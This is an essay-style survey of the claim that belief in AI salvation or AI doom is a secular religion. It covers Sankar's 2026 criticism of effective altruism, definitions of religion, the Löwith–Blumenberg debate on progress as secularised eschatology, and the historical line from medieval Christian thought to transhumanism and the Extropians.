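# The claim that belief in AI salvation and AI doom is a secular religion

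## What the comparison with religion claims

Some critics, scholars of religion and technologists argue that beliefs about future artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people amount to a secular religion, meaning a belief system that has no traditional god but serves the same functions as a religion. Some people who hold these beliefs expect such AI to end disease, poverty and perhaps death. Others expect it to kill everyone, and a fair number think either could happen.

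In a CBS News interview on 11 October 2026, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called effective altruism a "millenarian doomsday cult" (*Transcript*, 2026). Effective altruism is a movement that applies evidence and calculation to doing good, and many of its members worry about AI. Kanchwala's *'Attempted Coup'* (2026) reports that Sankar had also attacked the movement the month before, after several AI researchers resigned over safety concerns. In the interview, he discussed a warning of human extinction from Jacob Coxon, formerly of the AI company Anthropic. Sankar said Americans would be right to panic if this were a scientific critique, but he called it a "theological critique" and said Silicon Valley had filled the god-shaped hole in the human heart with a machine god.

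Sankar combined the claims that the movement looks like a religion, that it does for its members what a religion does, and that the public should therefore discount what they say. He said that America has about 2,000 AI researchers and that the vast majority share this worldview, but he gave no source for either claim. He also argued that the doomsayers had wrongly predicted mass unemployment by now and had wrongly thought an early language model, apparently GPT-2, too dangerous to release. That argument doesn't depend on the comparison with religion, because a bad forecasting record counts against any forecaster.

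### The vocabulary

Eschatology is teaching about the last things: how history, the world or a single person ends, and what follows. Christian eschatology includes the resurrection of the dead, the last judgement, heaven and hell. "Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling and first meant a revelation, like the vision of the world's future in the last book of the New Testament. Such visions so often concerned the end that the word came to mean the catastrophe itself. Apocalypticism is the expectation that the present order will soon end in a decisive event that reveals its meaning and brings a new order, which makes it narrower than fear of catastrophe. Millenarianism takes its name from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the same biblical book, and now covers belief in any coming transformation of life that is collective, complete and of this world, often with an organised movement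 behind it. Sankar's phrase therefore joins two separable ideas, since a person can expect doomsday without expecting a transformed world after it.

A superintelligence is a machine intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every field. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world beyond human prediction or control. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the underlying argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was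 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The step most open to attack is the one from each improvement to the next, because each must, on average, make at least one more possible. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers get smarter, the process levels off.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity". In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the transition would end the human era and he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He stood by both dates in 2024.

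These writers describe different events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist now best known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates existing trends past the arrival of superhuman machines. Kurzweil's approach fits badly with Good's sudden jump, and worse with Vinge's view that nobody can foresee what comes after. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described it as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Anyone who compares "the singularity" with the Second Coming therefore has to say which version they mean.

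### What would make it a religion

Scholars define religion in two broad ways. Substantive definitions identify a religion by its content, which is beliefs and practices that concern gods or other superhuman beings. Functional definitions identify it by what it does for people, such as binding them together, giving their lives a meaning or guiding their behaviour. The classic functional definition comes from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. In 1912 he defined religion as a unified system of beliefs and practices about sacred things (things "set apart and surrounded by prohibitions") that unites its adherents in one moral community. This definition doesn't require a god. In his account, worshippers venerate their own society.

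Suppose an engineer expects superintelligence by 2035, gives a tenth of her income to AI safety research and spends her weekends with people who expect the same. If a religion requires a supernatural being, her beliefs are not a religion, because the superintelligence she expects is a machine that people would build and the laws of physics would limit. If a "superhuman being" is enough, she is a borderline case, because a superintelligence is superhuman but she does not worship it and would rather nobody built it. On Durkheim's definition, the machine hardly matters, and the answer depends on whether her group treats anything as sacred and whether shared rites hold the group together. Someone would have to observe the group to find out.

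Both kinds of definition have problems. The historian Emilio Gentile, in *A Never-Never Religion, A Substitute for Religion, or a New Religion?*, points out that a definition based on a supernatural divinity would exclude Buddhism, which on his account has no place for God, and could include Nazism, which never denied a god but reinterpreted him to fit its own ideology. A definition based on superhuman beings may include Buddhism, but it runs into the problem with the engineer. The functional approach includes too much. Durkheim's own examples of sacred things included the fatherland, the French Revolution and Joan of Arc. If belief in superintelligence is a religion in that sense, then so is much patriotism, and the label no longer identifies anything specific to AI.

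### From communism to AI

Gentile notes that scholars who insist that religion requires a supernatural being find the phrase "secular religion" as contradictory as "square circle". The phrase caught on anyway, and historians commonly credit it to the French sociologist Raymond Aron, who used it in a 1944 article for doctrines that promise mankind salvation in this world. But Gentile traces it to the early 1930s. The Protestant theologian Adolf Keller wrote in 1936 that Bolshevism had turned Marxism into a secular religion, and two years later the journalist Frederik Voigt compared Marxism and National Socialism as secular religions.

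Most of these writers meant the comparison as a criticism, but people had also made such comparisons with approval. Abraham Lincoln wanted reverence for the laws to be the "political religion" of the nation, and Italian Fascists used the term for their own movement. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped in 1904 that eugenics would become a religious tenet of the future.

Aron used the phrase "secular religion" to attack communism. *In search of limits*, a study of the idea in his writings, finds that his first critique of communism, in his 1938 doctoral thesis, was philosophically powerful and did not use the idea. The phrase appeared in his wartime writings and became central in *The Opium of the Intellectuals* (1955). The study judges it a weak spot in the work of a thinker who usually defined his terms very precisely.

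In *Religion and Politics* (1953), the political theorist Hannah Arendt objected to treating ideologies as religions. She argued that communism was an ideology and doubted that anyone was entitled to call it a religion instead. Doing so assumes that communist reasoning deals with the same questions as traditional religion, which she thought was false. She also traced the habit to social scientists who had learned from Marx to disregard what people say about themselves and look for a hidden force. Her objection applies to AI with little change. Coxon, like most people who warn of extinction, presents his view as a judgement about a technology. Someone who calls that view a religion because of what it does for Coxon has set the judgement aside without examining it.

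The philosopher Émile P. Torres has done most to attach the phrase "secular religion" to AI. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group seven futurist movements, including effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres calls the group a secular religion that promises immortality and paradise. Torres speaks partly from experience, having left an evangelical upbringing for transhumanism (the movement to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of body and mind), which filled "a religion-shaped hole". Sankar uses nearly the same image, but mainly to criticise the AI safety movement. Torres sees those who fear AI and those who want it built as fast as possible as one family having a "clash of eschatologies". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI built fast, accused those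 who fear it of being an "apocalypse cult" in April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain affiliated with Harvard, agrees with Torres's TESCREAL account and goes further, calling the belief system more influential than most of the world's religions. But Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the account is highly polemical and leaves out the many strands of AI's history that do not fit it.

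Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, uses Torres's phrase without the accusation. Her 2026 essay in The Immanent Frame, *Beginning the intelligence age*, describes Torres's charge as one of "counterfeit secularity", in which the AI world claims to run on logic and science and the critic exposes it as something like Christianity in disguise. Van Geuns thinks that trying to rescue people who have been duped usually obscures more than it reveals. For her, secular religion is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that points scholars to where people are placing their hopes for a better future. Scholars then have to find out how those hopes take hold.

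Van Geuns's own answer is that a new age has to take over from an old one. Galton presented eugenics as the heir to religion, which meant treating religion as powerful but past its time. Altman, in announcing an "intelligence age", thanks earlier generations for building the "scaffolding" of progress, which makes their society a preparation for something else. She finds the AI version startlingly literal, because companies train their models on humanity's shared writing and images, then sell the result by subscription as the intelligence that will succeed ours. Her reading of how a few executives write is persuasive, but it rests mainly on their public manifestos, so it cannot show what their engineers believe. It also leaves open whether the promised machines will work.

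The essay belongs to a forum on The Immanent Frame, a website run by the Social Science Research Council, an American research body. In their introduction, *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen explain that the forum grew out of a panel at the University of Toronto on "alignment", the problem of making AI act on human values. They are less restrained than van Geuns and use the comparison with religion as an accusation rather than a guidepost. They write that the singularity looks like a fantasy about a "messianic robot God", and they complain that talk of a barely controllable machine deity draws attention away from the growing power of corporations.

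### Four claims, and the evidence each would need

Much of the quarrel comes from treating as one claim what are really four.

The descent claim is that beliefs about AI come historically from religious ones. To establish it, a historian needs evidence of who read whom, which people moved from one movement to the next, and which texts spread the idea. Similarity is not enough, because two groups can arrive at similar hopes separately. Good's 1965 argument, for instance, has no apparent religious premise. A historian who thinks it has religious origins must either find the source or show that readers adopted it because an older religious expectation had prepared them for it.

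A resemblance claim is much easier to make. Torres likens the singularity to the Rapture, and cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, to the resurrection of the dead. The trouble is that lists like this tend to include the similarities and leave out the differences. A fair comparison would choose the points to be compared beforehand, record the differences too, and check whether beliefs nobody calls religious, such as those about nuclear war, resemble religion as closely. It would also have to compare particular people, because their beliefs differ too much for one template to fit them all well. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer from the San Francisco Bay Area, objects that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal.

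The function claim is that AI beliefs give their holders the meaning, belonging, rules and hope that religion gives. Evidence for it has to come from believers' lives. Observation, interviews and surveys could support it, ideally with a comparison group, since plenty of people get meaning and friends from their work. Torres's testimony is evidence about one person. Sankar's is much weaker, because he told his interviewer that many AI researchers have taken up smoking to signal their faith that AI will cure cancer but gave no names or numbers.

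The debunking claim is that if these beliefs descend from religion, resemble it or meet the same needs, that is a reason to think them false or unjustified. Sankar argued this way when he told viewers to hear a theological critique where they had heard a scientific one. The claim needs a further premise, roughly that people hold these beliefs because of the inheritance or the need and would hold them whatever the evidence. Showing that the beliefs descend from religion does not establish that premise. Van Geuns makes a related point against Gebru and Torres, who warn that the ideologies behind AI are rooted in eugenics. Eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century and statistics developed alongside it, so the association is too widespread to discredit those ideologies.

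One can therefore accept the claims about descent, resemblance and function and still reject the debunking. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, comes close to that position in an interview with Louis Brickell, *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*. She says that no religious or cultural idea emerges from nothing and that new AI gods fit existing templates, but also that "religion" should not be a dirty word for the way people tell stories about AI. She thinks the long religious conversation about such questions has something to offer the people now asking them. Debunkers can also make their case without comparing the belief to religion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball treats extinction by AI as a story the industry has imposed, so the suspect source of the belief is commerce.

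## The philosophical dispute over progress as secularised eschatology

In the 1960s, German philosophers argued over an earlier version of the claim that beliefs about AI descend from religion. They disagreed about whether belief in progress, the idea that human history as a whole is moving towards something better, is Christian hope without God. If it is, a forecast that machines will end disease and death looks like the latest form of that hope. But critics of AI need a different account of where such forecasts come from if belief in progress has its own origins.

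### Löwith's argument

The classic statement is *Meaning in History* (1949), by the German philosopher Karl Löwith. He argues that the Greeks and Romans saw plants, cities and peoples grow and decay, and the stars return to their places, and expected history to follow the same cycle. Judaism and Christianity taught instead that God created the world once, from nothing, and will end it once. Events between those points form a single history and take their meaning from where it is leading. For Christians, that history has its centre in Christ and its goal in the last judgement.

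In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, philosophers from Condorcet to Hegel, Marx and Comte kept the idea that history moves in a single line towards fulfilment, but dropped God. In *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a paper that announced his book, Löwith finds this change already in Voltaire, who replaced the will of God with human will and reason. On Löwith's reading, the French anarchist Proudhon held that man must replace God and that belief in progress must replace faith in providence, God's guidance of events. These philosophers also explained dark ages and other setbacks as necessary stages of progress, though no historian could have observed that they were necessary. Löwith argues that they could think this way only because they presupposed a future goal, an idea that could only have come from Jewish and Christian faith. The Greeks, who did not have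 that faith, never produced a philosophy of history.

Löwith also thought the modern idea of progress was incoherent. Torbidoni (2020) explains in *Secularization, a valid category* that Löwith considered both older views of time consistent. The ancients saw time as a circle that repeats endlessly, and medieval Christians saw it as a straight line with an end. The moderns want a line without an end, and they expect human nature to improve along it. Löwith granted that science and technology advance, but he thought human nature stays the same.

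Themata Mixta's *That The Modern World Is Both Christian And Un-Christian* (2024) reproduces a passage in which he writes that the modern world looks Christian by the standard of classical antiquity but un-Christian by the standard of genuine Christianity. Comparisons between AI and religion run into the same difficulty, because the result depends on the standard used. The singularity looks Christian when compared with the Greek idea of cyclical history, since it happens once and changes everything, but it looks like engineering when compared with the Gospels.

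The weakest step is the claim that belief in progress had only one possible source. Löwith's book works backwards from the nineteenth century to the Bible, a method that is useful for finding precursors but likely to miss independent origins. Robert Wallace, who translated Löwith's main opponent, Hans Blumenberg, into English, points out that Löwith never considers a simpler explanation, that people who had seen science, trade and revolution succeed may have projected that success onto the whole of history.

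The political philosopher Eric Voegelin made a similar diagnosis, as a criticism, in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). He charged that modern movements try to achieve within history, by human action, a fulfilment that Christians had placed beyond history and left to God. He thought this was dangerous. He also thought it was an intellectual error, because the future is unknown and so nobody can know the whole course of history, let alone bring about its fulfilment. He called such movements Gnostic, after ancient sects that thought the world evil and promised escape through special knowledge.

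### Blumenberg's demand for proof

Blumenberg (1983) gives the most thorough reply in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, cited here in Wallace's translation. The German original came out in 1966, and Blumenberg revised it in the 1970s to answer his critics.

Blumenberg objects to sentences of the form "B is the secularised A" when they are meant to explain B. He accepts "secularisation" as a description of changes such as churches losing members and states taking over schools. Scholars of his day often used the formula to explain things, treating the modern work ethic as secularised monastic asceticism, the university examination as a secularised Last Judgement, and even the dandy as a secular descendant of the Christian saints. Such an explanation implies that something passed from A to B and survived the change, and that B makes no sense without it. Because the formula is so easy to apply,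 Blumenberg wants to know what would prove it.

Blumenberg took his standard from law, where "secularisation" meant the transfer of Church property to lay owners, as when German princes divided up bishoprics in 1803. Anyone who complains of such a seizure has to identify the property, show that the Church rightfully owned it, and show that the other side took it unilaterally. Blumenberg argues that a historian who makes the same complaint about progress has to identify a specific belief, show that it was originally Christian, and show that modern thinkers took it from Christianity. Providence was not originally Christian, because early Christian writers took it from Greek philosophy. Eschatology is a better candidate, since it originated in the Bible.

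The legal model explains why Blumenberg hears the word as an accusation. Someone who calls progress secularised eschatology implies that modern people hold property that belongs to someone else and have hidden or forgotten the debt. VoegelinView's *Hans Blumenberg*, an essay on the book, divides the charge into three parts: decline, because the modern idea is the old one without its transcendence; borrowing, because the moderns invented nothing; and lying, because they pretend otherwise. Blumenberg also shows that the tactic is old. Early Christian writers claimed that the Greek philosophers had secretly learned from the Bible, and Augustine told Christians to take the truths that pagans wrongly possessed and put them to proper use. But the notion that an idea belongs to whoever first thought of it is modern, so anyone who brings the charge on behalf of the Middle Ages relies on a modern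 rule.

Hermann Zabel, who traced the history of the word "secularisation", objected that most serious authors had used it loosely, without thinking of confiscated church land. Blumenberg accepted the history but replied that the loose use explains nothing, and that a writer who wants the word to explain something must say what was transferred, from whom and to whom. This is a fair demand of people who use the word as an accusation. It has less force against someone who says only that one idea helped make another possible, because that claim does not require anything to have been transferred.

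### Where progress came from

Even setting the legal model aside, Blumenberg thought eschatology too different from the idea of progress to have turned into it. Eschatology concerns an event that breaks into history from outside and is unlike anything in it, whereas the idea of progress extrapolates from something present at every moment to a future that history itself produces.

They also inspired different feelings. Löwith thought hope was what Christians and moderns had in common. But by the time the idea of progress appeared, the last things had long inspired more dread than hope. The first Christians had called for their Lord to return, but the Church was very soon praying for the end to be postponed. Someone who dreads the end of the world may want more time, but that alone gives him no reason to expect things to improve.

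Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to fields where people had already experienced it. Astronomers gained accuracy by comparing observations made far apart in time, so their science depended on cooperation between people who would never meet. The new idea of method, a set of rules anyone could follow, made knowledge look like a single project that outlasts everyone who works on it. In literature, seventeenth-century writers quarrelled over whether modern authors could equal the ancients, and those who thought they could denied that antiquity had set permanent models. Later thinkers extended the idea of progress to technology, then society, then history as a whole.

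In Blumenberg's account, the idea of endless progress began as resignation rather than as a borrowing from God's infinity. Descartes had seriously hoped to complete physics and medicine in his own lifetime, and when such hopes failed, completion came to seem out of reach. Blumenberg saw a moral advantage in endless progress. If history had a final goal, people who claimed to know it could justify using everyone else as a means to it, and endless progress removes that justification.

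All this explains why a seventeenth-century scholar expected astronomy to improve, but not yet why so many people later concluded that history as a whole was bound to improve.

### Self-assertion and reoccupation

Blumenberg argues that Christianity helped to bring about the modern age by creating a problem to which modern people responded. Late medieval theologians, above all William of Ockham, stressed God's unlimited power so heavily that the world no longer seemed dependable. In their view, God could have made any world and could unmake this one simply because he willed it. People could hope for the next life, but that depended on a grace nobody could earn. The alternative was to find out what security and knowledge human beings could build for themselves, as if there were no God. Blumenberg calls this response self-assertion, and he holds that it did not require people to take over any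 Christian doctrine.

Christianity also left behind a question about the meaning and pattern of history as a whole, which the Greeks had not asked. Christian doctrine had answered it with the Creation and the Last Judgement. When that answer lost credibility, modern thinkers still felt obliged to supply one, so they expanded the idea of progress from a modest claim that things can improve into a law that they must.

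Blumenberg uses the term "reoccupation" for what happens when a new idea takes over a position that an older one has left vacant in people's picture of the world, and serves the same function with entirely different content. The philosophies of history resemble theology because philosophers were answering theology's question with material from the sciences, which could not support an answer on that scale. Blumenberg could therefore defend the possibility of progress while giving up its inevitability, and could acknowledge the resemblance without conceding that the idea of progress was taken from theology.

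### Löwith's answer and later verdicts

Löwith replied in a 1968 review, which Torbidoni translates. He said he had claimed only that biblical prophecy and Christian eschatology created a "horizon of futurity" that made the modern concept of history possible. He denied having called the modern world a mere Christian heresy. He did not see the difference between an event from outside the world and a process within it as an objection, because secularising a hope means moving it from outside the world to inside it. He also pointed out that Blumenberg rejects the idea of substances that persist through history, yet demands that Löwith produce one.

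These answers defend Löwith's thesis by weakening it. Saying that Christianity provided a horizon that made the idea of progress possible is a much weaker claim than saying it was the idea's sole source, and it is hard to distinguish from the inherited question that Blumenberg describes. The point about secularising is also too broad, because if every difference between the Christian idea and the modern one counts as an effect of secularisation, no difference could count against the theory.

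Torbidoni thinks that Blumenberg attacked a straw man, because Löwith was asking about the goal of philosophies of history and Blumenberg about their origin. An idea can originate in astronomy and still have the goal that Christians hoped for, so they could both be right, and Löwith did accept that science gave history an impetus of its own. This resolves only part of the dispute, because Löwith also says in his review that the biblical tradition made modern progress possible. That is a claim about causes, so Blumenberg was entitled to ask for evidence.

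Wallace largely sides with Blumenberg. So does Fernández (2021) in *Blumenberg, Worldmaking, and Belatedness*, adding that the accepted conclusions have tended to favour Blumenberg. Fernández also points to work by Sjoerd Griffioen that is much more charitable to Löwith. Gordon (2019), in *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, criticises Blumenberg for an "unrealistic image of disconnected modernity". The charge seems too strong, since Blumenberg traces the modern age to a crisis in medieval theology. It is fairer as a complaint about content, because he thinks questions carry over from one age to the next but answers hardly ever do. Gordon credits him with seeing that the modern age may have values of its own, which nobody needs to rescue by translating them from religion.

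### An intelligence explosion as a test case

Neither Löwith nor Blumenberg was considering machine intelligence, so applying their theories to it goes beyond what they argued. An intelligence explosion is still a useful test because it fits both sides of Blumenberg's main distinction. It would be a process within history, because each machine would design the next, but also a break in history if Vinge was right that nobody can see past it.

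Löwith's theory fits belief in AI salvation. Someone who expects superintelligence to abolish disease and death, and who sees earlier centuries as preparation for it, believes that history has one direction and a final fulfilment. The theory fits this belief even better than it fits ordinary belief in progress, which Löwith criticised for having no end point.

Löwith's theory fits Good's argument badly. Good's premises are about machines and who can design them, and none of them requires history to have a goal. The theory also fits poorly with the views of people who expect AI to kill everyone. They see history moving in a single direction towards a future event, but they don't expect fulfilment, and Löwith held that moderns inherited the hope of fulfilment from Christians. He could answer that these people inherited the idea of judgement without that of salvation, but he would need separate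 evidence for this, since his argument about progress does not supply it.

Voegelin's charge applies to someone who wants to build a superintelligence to bring about paradise, but not to someone who wants to stop the project, because that person is trying to prevent the end of history.

An intelligence explosion counts as progress by Blumenberg's test because nothing in it comes from outside history. Human beings start it, physical laws govern it, and the forecast draws on experience with computers. But Blumenberg also says that progress extrapolates from a structure present at every moment, and no machine was designing its own successors when Good wrote in 1965. An intelligence explosion would also threaten the human self-assertion that Blumenberg places at the centre of the modern age, because people who started it to gain control over their circumstances could lose control to the machine.

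Blumenberg's distinction between progress and eschatology fits beliefs about AI least well on the question of speed. He considers the suggestion that the modern sense of acceleration is itself apocalyptic, descended from the belief that God will shorten the time before the end. He replies that shortening the time the world has left is quite different from speeding up the work meant to make the world a better place to live in. He sees no sign of the limiting case, an "accelerated running out of history" that would erase the distinction. An intelligence explosion that ended in extinction would be that limiting case, because the acceleration of research would itself shorten the time left.

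Blumenberg's concept of reoccupation works better because it separates a forecast from the use people make of it. Someone can accept the engineering claim that machines may soon improve their own designs, yet reject the idea that history has been leading up to this, which answers the old question about history as a whole. But it is hard to tell when a reoccupation has taken place. A forecast that everyone will die has consequences for the whole of history because of its scale, whether or not the forecaster felt any inherited need to explain history. Applying Blumenberg's theory would require some sign of that need, such as a forecaster who keeps looking for a meaning in history after the technical question has an answer.

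### What a debt would prove

Even if Löwith were right and a historian showed that the expectation of a singularity came from Christian hope, that would not settle whether the expectation is true. Inferring an idea's truth or falsity directly from its origin is the genetic fallacy. Löwith himself said that legitimacy and illegitimacy apply to verifiable property relations and are too narrow to describe how ideas pass from one age to another. The VoegelinView essay finds it hard to state exactly what Western culture is supposed to owe Christianity. Blumenberg does not think a clean origin would justify an idea either, since he writes that explaining something as a response to a provocation does not justify it. He speaks of the legitimacy of the modern age only because others had disputed it.

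A question's origin may still affect how people handle it. Wallace raises the objection that a question deserves attention on its merits, however it arose. He replies on Blumenberg's behalf that nobody has to forbid the question, but if every attempt to answer it has failed for centuries, learning where it first made sense may show why. A person who sees that "what is history for?" came from a doctrine of creation and judgement has a reason not to expect a forecast about computers to answer it, though the question's origin does not show whether the forecast is correct.

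Philosophical theory cannot settle which account is true of particular people. If Löwith is right about the singularity, the historical record should contain writers who held the religious hope and the technical one together, and readers who took the technical one from them. If Blumenberg is right, it should contain people who reached the forecast from their experience of machines and only later gave it a meaning for all of history. Each account could be true of different people, and their texts might look much the same.

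## The historical record from Christian hope to transhumanism

Documents can help show whether the expectation of a singularity descends from religion. A writer who names a predecessor, quotes him or introduces his book leaves proof of borrowing. Two writers who grew up with the same Bible may use the same story without having heard of each other, which is evidence only of a shared culture. Sometimes two ideas are alike without either connection, perhaps because most people everywhere want to avoid death. Histories that trace a line from medieval monks to AI laboratories usually include all three kinds of link without distinguishing between them.

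### Noble's thousand years

The longest of these genealogies is the historian David Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997). It starts in the ninth century, when Noble thinks Christians first connected the useful arts (crafts such as milling and metalwork) with redemption. He makes a pure descent claim, that Western technology and Christianity grew up together, so engineers took over religious hopes along with the tools, often without knowing it. He denies that technology "has become a new (secular) religion in and of itself", in a passage Scialabba quotes in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*.

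Noble begins with the Fall. In the Christian account, God made Adam in his own likeness and gave him command of nature, and Adam's sin damaged both. Early Christian writers treated the crafts as a distraction from spiritual life or, at best, a consolation in a fallen world. The ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena and the twelfth-century teacher Hugh of St Victor instead saw the crafts as a way to help restore the divine likeness. Benedictine monks meanwhile equipped their monasteries with watermills, clocks and forges.

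Joachim of Fiore, a Calabrian abbot who died in 1202, added a timetable. He divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and he thought the third was close. In Noble's account, as summarized in *Revisiting “The Religion of Technology”* (The Frailest Thing, 2012), the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon combined the two ideas in his belief that progress in the arts both prepared for the coming kingdom and was a sign that it was near. Bacon also tried to make an elixir of life. An essay on the Oxford Martin School website places him early in a minority tradition of Christians who thought people could bring about the resurrection through science, while most Christians expected God to do it.

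The link from Joachim to Roger Bacon is thin but documented. Bacon named Joachim among the prophets whose writings the Church should study to prepare for Antichrist. There is less to connect Joachim with Francis Bacon, the English statesman who campaigned for experimental science three and a half centuries later. Francis Bacon ended his *Novum Organum* (1620) by writing that humanity lost both its innocence and its command of nature at the Fall, and that faith can partly repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. The book's title page carries a verse from the Book of Daniel about knowledge increasing at the time of the end. Joachim had used the same prophecy, but Francis Bacon could have taken it directly from Daniel, so the shared verse doesn't show that Joachim influenced him. Noble's case is still well supported for Francis Bacon himself, who stated the religious purpose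 in his own words.

A stated purpose may be an excuse, however. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”*, Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies at the University of Dayton, suspects that people wanted better machines anyway and justified them in whatever terms their culture accepted. Medieval enthusiasts for science had a particular need to do so, since others suspected them of worldliness or even magic. Barnes points out that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new methods of making glass all came before Joachim. This doesn't refute Noble, who starts three centuries before Joachim. But Scialabba's summary partly supports Barnes, because it leaves the cause of the new theology uncertain. It suggests that the horse collar and the iron plough had perhaps already transformed daily life north of the Alps, in which case the inventions changed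 the theology.

Noble shows that many engineers and astronauts in the American space programme were devout. The crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis in a Christmas Eve broadcast in 1968, and Buzz Aldrin took communion on the moon. Barnes accepts that these people connected their work with their faith, but he also asks what proportion of their colleagues did. Without that figure, the examples may show only that the United States was a religious country.

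Noble's evidence is thinner when he gets to AI. According to Trotter (1998), in a review also called *The Religion of Technology*, Noble traces the field to Descartes's wish to free the mind from the body, and he quotes enthusiasts who thought humanity was destined to hand over life and intelligence to computers. But the same chapter describes the pioneers working on wartime code-breaking and the atomic bomb, and Marvin Minsky, a leading promoter of AI, taking military money. War and funding are enough to explain this work without a religious motive. Trotter also notes that Noble leaves out ancient Greece and medieval Islam and barely mentions the Soviet space programme. Noble most needs these comparisons to support his thesis, since an officially atheist state put the first satellite and the first human being into orbit.

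### From Fedorov to Tipler

Russia also supplies the clearest example of what Noble was looking for. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian who died in 1903, taught that the living have a duty to literally raise the dead. He wanted humanity to stop fighting, gain control of nature, recover and reassemble the scattered particles of every ancestor's body, and settle other planets to make room for everyone. He read the biblical prophecies of doom as warnings of what would happen if people failed to unite for this work. Fedorov himself turned the Christian resurrection into an engineering project, so nobody has to infer its religious source.

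Fedorov's influence on transhumanism is hard to establish because of who read him. Dostoevsky and Tolstoy knew his ideas and admired them. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who later worked out the theory of rocket flight, studied in Fedorov's library as a teenager, though how much of the philosophy he took from there is disputed. Followers published Fedorov's writings only after his death, and a substantial English selection did not appear until 1990, so British and American writers of the 1920s are unlikely to have drawn on him. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later popularised the idea of superintelligence, does not mention him in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), which goes from Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin to the British scientists of the 1920s. The documented link to AI came later, when Ben Goertzel, who helped to spread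 the term "artificial general intelligence", took the Russians' name "cosmism" for a 2010 manifesto. Goertzel had already held such views for years, so he seems to have adopted Fedorov as a predecessor rather than learned from him.

In Britain the chain of influence started with the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, whose best-selling essay *Daedalus* (1923) predicted genetic improvement and artificial wombs. It prompted several books about the future, including *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) by the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Bernal was a communist who had grown up Catholic in Ireland, and his title is the traditional Christian list of the soul's three enemies. He recast them as problems for science: the physical environment, the body, and the irrational parts of the mind. He predicted that people would live in hollow globes in space, keep their brains alive inside machines, and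 join them into larger minds. He also wondered whether humanity might eventually dissolve into light. Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Freeman Dyson both said they admired the book, so its influence is easy to trace. Bernal's Catholic childhood explains his title, but we can only guess whether it also explains his idea of keeping brains alive in machines.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, deliberately combined Christian teaching with evolution. He thought evolution was producing a layer of shared consciousness around the earth and would end with all minds converging in an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. His superiors refused to let him publish his main book, and it came out only after his death in 1955. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition.

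That introduction is the best-documented point of contact between the Christian and transhumanist traditions. In it, Huxley praised Teilhard's vision of evolution but could not follow him in reconciling it with the supernatural parts of Christianity. Huxley did not get his own hopes from Teilhard. He published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927, and the two men did not meet until 1946.

Huxley gave transhumanism its name. He wrote in 1957 that the human species as a whole could transcend itself and that "We need a name for this new belief." He had long argued that people needed a religion and that evolution could supply one without a god. This is very close to what Blumenberg called reoccupation, and Huxley said openly that he was doing it. A much older English translation of Dante's *Paradiso* uses "transhuman" to describe the poet's change as he enters heaven, but this is only a resemblance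 unless someone shows that Huxley had the line in mind.

The physicist Frank Tipler openly borrowed Teilhard's term. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he argued that if the universe collapsed in a "Big Crunch", a civilisation could perform unlimited computation in the last moments and use it to resurrect everyone who had ever lived by simulating them. Bostrom calls this line from Teilhard to Tipler an "eschatological version" of the singularity. He adds that it never caught on among transhumanists or scientists, and that cosmologists now expect the universe to expand forever, which rules out Tipler's prediction. Bostrom had reason to play down this ancestry, because he wanted to make transhumanism academically respectable and free it from the "cultishness" some critics saw. But he seems right on this point, since the argument that machines could improve their own designs doesn't depend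 on Tipler's cosmology.

### The Extropians and the young Yudkowsky

The people who carried these ideas into the AI world met through a magazine and a mailing list. Max More, who had moved from Britain to California, founded the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. They used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. The Extropians advocated boundless expansion, self-transformation and optimism, and at first their politics were strongly libertarian. Many people first encountered transhumanism through the mailing list in the 1990s.

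In a 1990 essay, More granted that religion had given people meaning and purpose, complained that it held back progress, and offered his own philosophy as a replacement. Like Huxley, he wanted different beliefs to serve the purposes of religion. An older futurist, FM-2030 (born F. M. Esfandiary, the son of an Iranian diplomat), listed the absence of religious belief among the signs that someone was becoming "transhuman". He fits poorly into a history that traces transhumanism to Benedictine monasteries.

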